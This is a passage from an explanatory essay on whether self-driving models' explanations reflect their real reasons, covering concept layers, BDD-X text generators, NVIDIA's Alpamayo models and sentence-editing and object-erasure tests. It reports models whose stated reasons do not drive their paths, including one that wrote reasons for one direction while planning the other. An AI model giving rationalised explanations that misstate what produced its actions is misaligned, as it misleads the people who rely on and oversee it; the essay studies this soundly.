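The studies in the *Nature* version come closer to measuring prediction. According to The Rundown, one online study included nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. A separate study of situational awareness analysed 99 people who had passed attention checks, and compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a harder test than comparing them with a generic message, because speed and steering are good clues to what a car will do next. The researchers reported that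 the concepts improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, including during surprising events. The ratings of animated traffic that Gyevnar and colleagues collected instead measured which explanations people liked.

In the recordings for the larger study, a person was driving the car on public roads around Las Vegas, so the concept scores on the screen did not produce its movements. "Approaching stopped vehicle" may help someone foresee braking because human drivers also brake for stopped vehicles. The study is good evidence that concepts direct people's attention to useful parts of a scene, but weaker evidence that they show how this planner decides. Tomov writes of a car "operating on a private test track and on public roads", which a reader could easily take to mean that CW-Net drove the car through the city.

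The researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited number of scenarios. Nobody has shown that its explanations prevent crashes. Drivers needed time to make sense of the percentages, and the researchers warn that a display in a production car must not distract them. In the cyclist test, the driver changed his behaviour gradually over repeated runs, and a passenger who meets an ambulance once would not have that chance. An engineer reviewing the recording afterwards would have as much time as she needed, so she may be a better audience for this kind of explanation.

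### The limits of a fixed list

A concept layer also commits its designers to a fixed list of concepts. If they leave out "emergency vehicle", a strict layer cannot pass on to the planner that an approaching vehicle is an ambulance. It can still report a vehicle, which is enough for the car to avoid a collision but not to pull over when an ambulance comes up behind. A leaky layer may pass the information through under another concept's label.

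One compromise is to let the network also use information outside the named concepts. "Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" (2022), by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, adds a second, unlabeled component that corrects the prediction made from the concepts. This recovers accuracy but leaves the explanations openly incomplete. Engineers can switch off the second component to see how much a decision depended on it. If the car still stops for the ambulance, the named concepts were enough on that occasion.

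The designers could instead lengthen the list. In studies with people, reported in "Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations" (2023), Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations became much less useful beyond about 32 concepts, though some methods used hundreds or thousands. Censi and colleagues' estimate that fully covering the law in one place would take 200 rules suggests that driving would need more than 32 concepts. A display could show only the two or three that mattered at a given moment, as long as the planner had relied on so few. If 60 concepts had each contributed a little to the stop, showing only the top three would misrepresent the decision.

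Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many of the concepts used to explain a network's classifications were harder to learn than the classes themselves. The same might be true in driving, where a network can learn to brake for large objects that cross its path well before it can tell an ambulance from a delivery van. An explanation that named the type of vehicle would then depend on a less reliable classification than the braking does.

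In "Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations" (2026), Antonio De Santis and colleagues argue that concepts chosen in advance may not be learnable from the data or may be of little use for the task. They instead take a network that already performs well and use a sparse autoencoder to find the patterns it relies on. A language model that can process images then names each pattern and labels a selection of pictures with it, and the researchers train a new concept layer on those labels. When they compared models that used the same number of concepts per decision, theirs were more accurate than earlier concept bottleneck models.

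They tested the method on image classification, and a driving planner would be harder. The names are guesses from examples, so they could be wrong in the same way as the names Motzkus and Bernhard gave to patterns in their planners. A pattern that the language model called "ambulance" might really respond to flashing lights, and some patterns would need a coined word because no existing one fits. But before training anything, engineers could use the list to check which distinctions the original planner had learned. If no pattern separated ambulances from other large vehicles, the planner had probably never learned the difference, and a unit labelled "ambulance" would have as little information to draw on as "close to cyclist" did in Motional's car. The engineers would first have to train the planner on scenes in which the difference mattered.

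## When a driving model states its reasons in words, are they its reasons?

Unlike a concept layer, which is limited to a fixed list, a driving model that writes sentences can mention an ambulance, a school bus or a frightened cow without anyone having planned for it. But its driving decisions don't necessarily depend on those sentences.

### A text generator that watches a controller

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues attached a text generator to a driving network, called the controller. The controller used the last four images from a dashboard camera to predict the car's acceleration and change of course. It divided the view into 240 regions and gave each one an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Regions with weights near zero could hardly affect the driving, though a large weight did not guarantee an effect.

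The generator wrote what the car was doing and why, for example that it was slowing down because the light was red. It also received the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. Kim and colleagues built three versions:

- With strong alignment, the generator used the controller's own attention weights.
- With weak alignment, it had its own weights, but training penalised it for differing from the controller.
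- The rationalising version had its own weights and no penalty. It still received the car's predicted movements but could look for a reason anywhere in the picture.

The penalty for weak alignment was the sum, over all regions, of c × (ln c − ln g), where c is the controller's attention weight and g is the generator's. Suppose the controller puts 0.9 of its attention on an ambulance and 0.1 on a traffic light. If the generator's weights are the same, the penalty is zero. If the generator divides its attention equally, the penalty is 0.37, and if it reverses the two weights, the penalty is 1.76.

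In one clip, the controller attended to a vehicle ahead. The aligned versions' explanation was that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalising version's was that the car was turning right. Alignment therefore helped, but it has the same limitation as PilotNet's map. The generator might output "ambulance" when the controller had responded to a large moving shape in the same place. Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and then froze it, so the generator's output could not change the driving.

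### Why matching a human explanation is not enough

To train the generator, Kim and colleagues made BDD-X, a collection of 6,984 dashboard videos of people driving, covering more than 77 hours and 26,000 actions. Online workers who knew US driving rules watched the videos, imagined they were driving instructors, and entered what the driver did and why in separate boxes. They could not ask the drivers for their reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are themselves rationalisations, and that nobody can supply the controller's true reasons for comparison.

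The researchers scored the generator by how closely its reasons matched the workers'. On a measure of shared wording, the best weakly aligned version scored 69.5, the best strongly aligned version 66.1 and the rationalising version 62.0. Human judges then rated reasons for 250 clips, accepting 66 per cent from the weakly aligned version, 64 per cent from the rationalising version and 62.4 per cent from the strongly aligned version. The strongly aligned version, which was the most closely tied to the controller, therefore came last with the judges, although the gaps amount to only a few clips.

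These scores can't measure faithfulness. Suppose the controller has learned to brake when nearby cars brake, and a worker has written "because an ambulance is crossing". A generator gets full marks for producing the worker's explanation, even though that isn't why the controller braked, and loses marks for producing the correct one, "because the cars ahead have braked".

Researchers still use this kind of score. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, feed the network's decision into the part that selects reasons from a list of 21. Their new measure gives credit only when both the action and the reason are correct, but "correct" again means matching the labels. Supplying the decision makes it easier to select a reason that fits, but also easier to rationalise, as people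 do when they explain a choice they never made.

### How Alpamayo-R1 writes a reason and plans a path

Many newer systems are vision-language-action models, which produce both text and a path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these systems, warns that in some of them the text and the path come from the same visual features without the path depending on the text. NVIDIA designed the model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) so that the path could depend on the text. It works in four steps:

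1. The model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and, optionally, route instructions.
2. A language model that can process images writes a short reason for the next manoeuvre.
3. A separate network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of values for acceleration and curvature, covering about six seconds.
4. Equations of motion turn these values into a path.

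During step 3, the action expert can use the language model's stored activations for the sentence, the images and the car's motion. The sentence can therefore influence the path, but the action expert can also produce a path using only the activations for the images and motion.

NVIDIA used 700,000 labelled video segments to train the model to write reasons. People check or write roughly a tenth of such labels, and large models such as GPT-5 produce the rest. A human annotator watches the two seconds before the driver's decision and marks anything that might have mattered. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a fixed list, and writes a sentence connecting it to what they marked. This order stops annotators from citing something that had not yet happened. The list groups yielding to an emergency vehicle under the same decision as yielding to a pedestrian,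 but none of the 16 scenario types used to select clips is specifically about emergency vehicles. As in BDD-X, the reasons are an observer's account of someone else's driving.

A further stage of training uses three rewards. A large model grades the sentence from 0 to 5 for how well it agrees with the label. A rule-based check gives 1 if the manoeuvre in the sentence matches the path, and 0 if it doesn't. The last reward favours paths that are smooth, avoid collisions and stay close to what the human driver did.

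The rule-based check comes closest to rewarding faithfulness, and *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this stage of training improved the match between reasons and actions by 37 per cent. However, the check covers only the manoeuvre, so if the path slows down, "slowing for the ambulance" and "slowing for the cyclist" earn the same reward. The model can also earn this reward by writing a sentence that fits a path the images had already determined.

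Training on reasons improved the driving. In difficult scenes, a small version trained on paths alone had an average error of 0.994 metres in the best of its six proposed paths. Training on reasons as well reduced this to 0.868 metres. But the improvement doesn't show that the path depends on the sentence when the car is driving. Learning to write reasons may have taught the language model to pick out relevant objects, which would help the action expert whatever sentence the model wrote.

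NVIDIA makes a stronger claim on its developer page, that the reasoning text explains "why a vehicle makes specific decisions". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, likewise says in IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) that the models let cars explain their driving decisions. Developers are meant to use Alpamayo to train smaller models that run in the car, and a smaller model might learn to imitate the sentences without keeping whatever link they had to the path. In August NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super, a successor that also writes reasons and can be used commercially, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*.

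### Editing the sentence

Engineers can test whether a driving model's path depends on the reason it states. They let the model write its reason, then delete, alter or replace it before the model plans the path, keeping everything else the same. If the path doesn't change, the model was not using what it wrote.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, ran a test of this kind on a model they had trained themselves. They replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. Its planning score, out of 100, went from 92.56 to 92.39. They also trained versions without some of the usual information:

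| What the model had | Planning score |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, and written reasoning | 92.56 |
| Images, and motion and route data | 92.58 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.92 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.56 |

The model could apparently plan from its recent motion and its route, like the "blind" planners that did well on nuScenes. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not produce the plan.

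A planning score is an indirect measure because two different paths can score equally well. In another test, the researchers compared the direction given in the model's text with the direction of its planned path. They kept the images unchanged but mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so a history of moving left became one of moving right. In every sample they checked, the model wrote correct reasons for going one way and planned a path going the other.

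In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) directly measured how far the path moved when they edited the stated reasons of four models built by others. Any change of wording might disturb a model a little, so they also paraphrased each sentence and subtracted the paraphrase's effect from the edit's. If an edit moved the path by an average of 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.2, they attributed 0.6 metres to the change in meaning. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

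| Model | Sentence deleted | Replaced with filler | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.44 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | 0.19 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.03 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.10 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION needed some text to be present but responded less to its meaning. Changing ORION's stated decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did. This may be because ORION's planner receives a summary signal from the language model, not the text itself.

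Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning. Changing the decision moved its path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, and shifted the end of the path by 2.09 metres. Manalu and colleagues call this effect weak, but blanking every camera is a drastic change to compare it with. Two metres is a large shift if the edit turned "nudge left" into "nudge right", but very small if it turned "stop" into "drive on", since a car that continues at 10 metres per second for six seconds ends up 40 metres beyond one that stops within 20.

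The two Alpamayo models have the same design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 received the extra training with rewards. Inserting a decision from another scene moved its path by 0.48 metres, compared with 0.07 metres in the model without that training. This suggests that training can strengthen the link between sentence and path. Song and colleagues found no such benefit, but their reinforcement learning rewarded accurate paths and a proper format, not agreement between the reasoning and the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a more direct attempt, which adds a reward for faithfulness from a learned critic. If the critic also rewards text that only looks faithful, training will encourage such text, so engineers would still need to test the finished model by editing its sentences.

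A smaller experiment seems to contradict the result for Alpamayo-1.5. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's reasoning with several incompatible rationales, and its path stayed the same. They tested only one scene, so the average effect that Manalu and colleagues found across 349 scenes is better evidence. Both results can be right if the stated reasoning affects the path in some scenes but not in others.

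### Agreement without dependence

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited sentences matched the paths that followed. When AutoVLA wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5 the figure was 71 of 155, about what you would get by flipping a coin.

AutoVLA's words usually agreed with its path, although editing their meaning had little effect on the path. This may be because both depend on the driving instructions AutoVLA also receives. An instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. A passenger could then predict the turn from the text even though the text didn't cause it.

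Alpamayo-1.5's poor result may partly reflect how the researchers measured direction, which was by the side the path ended on. A car that nudges left around a lorry and then returns to its lane can end up slightly to the right, especially on a bend. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would be a fairer test of such small movements.

### "Yielding to ambulance"

Suppose a model writes "yielding to ambulance" and plans a stop at a green light. No other car has stopped, and nothing else blocks the junction. If engineers erase the ambulance from the images and run the model again, two things must change:

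- The new sentence must no longer give an ambulance as the reason.
- The new path must go through the junction.

Suppose a driving model stops the car and its explanation mentions an ambulance. The explanation can be tested by erasing the ambulance from the camera images and running the model again. If the explanation changes but the car's path doesn't, the ambulance was not what made the car stop. If only the path changes, the explanation still mentions an ambulance that is no longer there. Erasing a parked car that had nothing to do with the stop should change neither the explanation nor the path.

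The engineers have to remove the ambulance from every frame of every camera, along with its shadow and the reflections of its lights. They should also choose a moment before the car begins to brake. Otherwise the car's recorded motion will still show it slowing down, and a model that relies on recent motion may keep braking even though the ambulance has been removed.

Manalu and colleagues erased objects in this way for three of their models, using software that also removes shadows and glare. The new sentences consistently stopped citing the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depended on the images. The paths changed less reliably. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it was nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it was nudging left for another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same.

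If engineers edit only the sentence, what must change depends on the edit:

- "Giving way to ambulance" means the same thing, so the path should stay the same.
- "Driving on, road clear" reverses the decision. The path must change if the model drives by its stated decision.
- "Yielding to bus" keeps the decision and changes the reason. The path must change if the model treats ambulances and buses differently and relies on the sentence to tell it which one is there.

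Most of the edits by Song, Manalu and their colleagues changed the stated decision, so the results show more about whether "yielding" affects the path than about whether "ambulance" does. To test whether the stated reason affects the path, engineers would need many edits like the one from "ambulance" to "bus", in scenes where a driver would wait for an ambulance but go ahead of a bus.

A model's explanation can also be faithful even if editing the sentence never changes the path. Sarah told the examiner about the ambulance after she had stopped, so her words did not cause the stop, but they could still be true. Likewise, if erasing the ambulance reliably changes both the sentence and the path, the sentence may correctly name their shared cause. It may even be safer if a false sentence does not affect the path. If engineers insert "road clear" while the cameras show an ambulance, the car should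 not drive on.

### Which part has the concept?

If a driving model uses the word "ambulance" correctly in many different scenes, including ones with the tow trucks and unlit ambulances of the test-track trials, that is good evidence that its language model has something like the concept. The language model can also combine the word freely with others, as Evans's constraint requires.

A model can also write fluently about a scene while misjudging what matters on the road. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affected the car, which could come to affect it, and which were irrelevant. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 per cent correctly, less than the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model with the same underlying language model, answered 70.6 per cent correctly. Some of the gap may be due to format, because the researchers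 marked answers wrong if they could not parse them. Across all 13 models, how accurately a model answered was almost unrelated to how accurately it planned a path, though this comparison can't show whether any particular model's words affect its path.

Even if the language model represents ambulances well, that information may not reach the part of the system that steers. In the released Alpamayo model, a separate network called the action expert does the steering. It has 2.3 billion parameters, compared with 8.2 billion in the language model. The action expert might use the language model's information about ambulances, or only a signal to slow down.

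Engineers could test whether a model's stated reasons affect its driving by comparing two scenes. The scenes would be identical except that one has an ambulance with its lights on and the other has a bus at the same distance, far enough away for a driver to go first. If the model names both vehicles correctly but waits for both, the distinction affects the text but not the path. If it waits only for the ambulance, the engineers could swap the stored activations for the two sentences between the scenes and leave the image activations unchanged. If the car now waits for the bus, the distinction affected the path through the words. If its behaviour stays the same, the action expert probably relied on the images for the distinction.

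If the distinction came through the words, the action expert might have no concept of an ambulance and respond only to "yielding". The car would still have stopped because its language model had recognised an ambulance. Sarah's control of the brake pedal may also work the same way for an ambulance and a lorry, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't know what an ambulance is.
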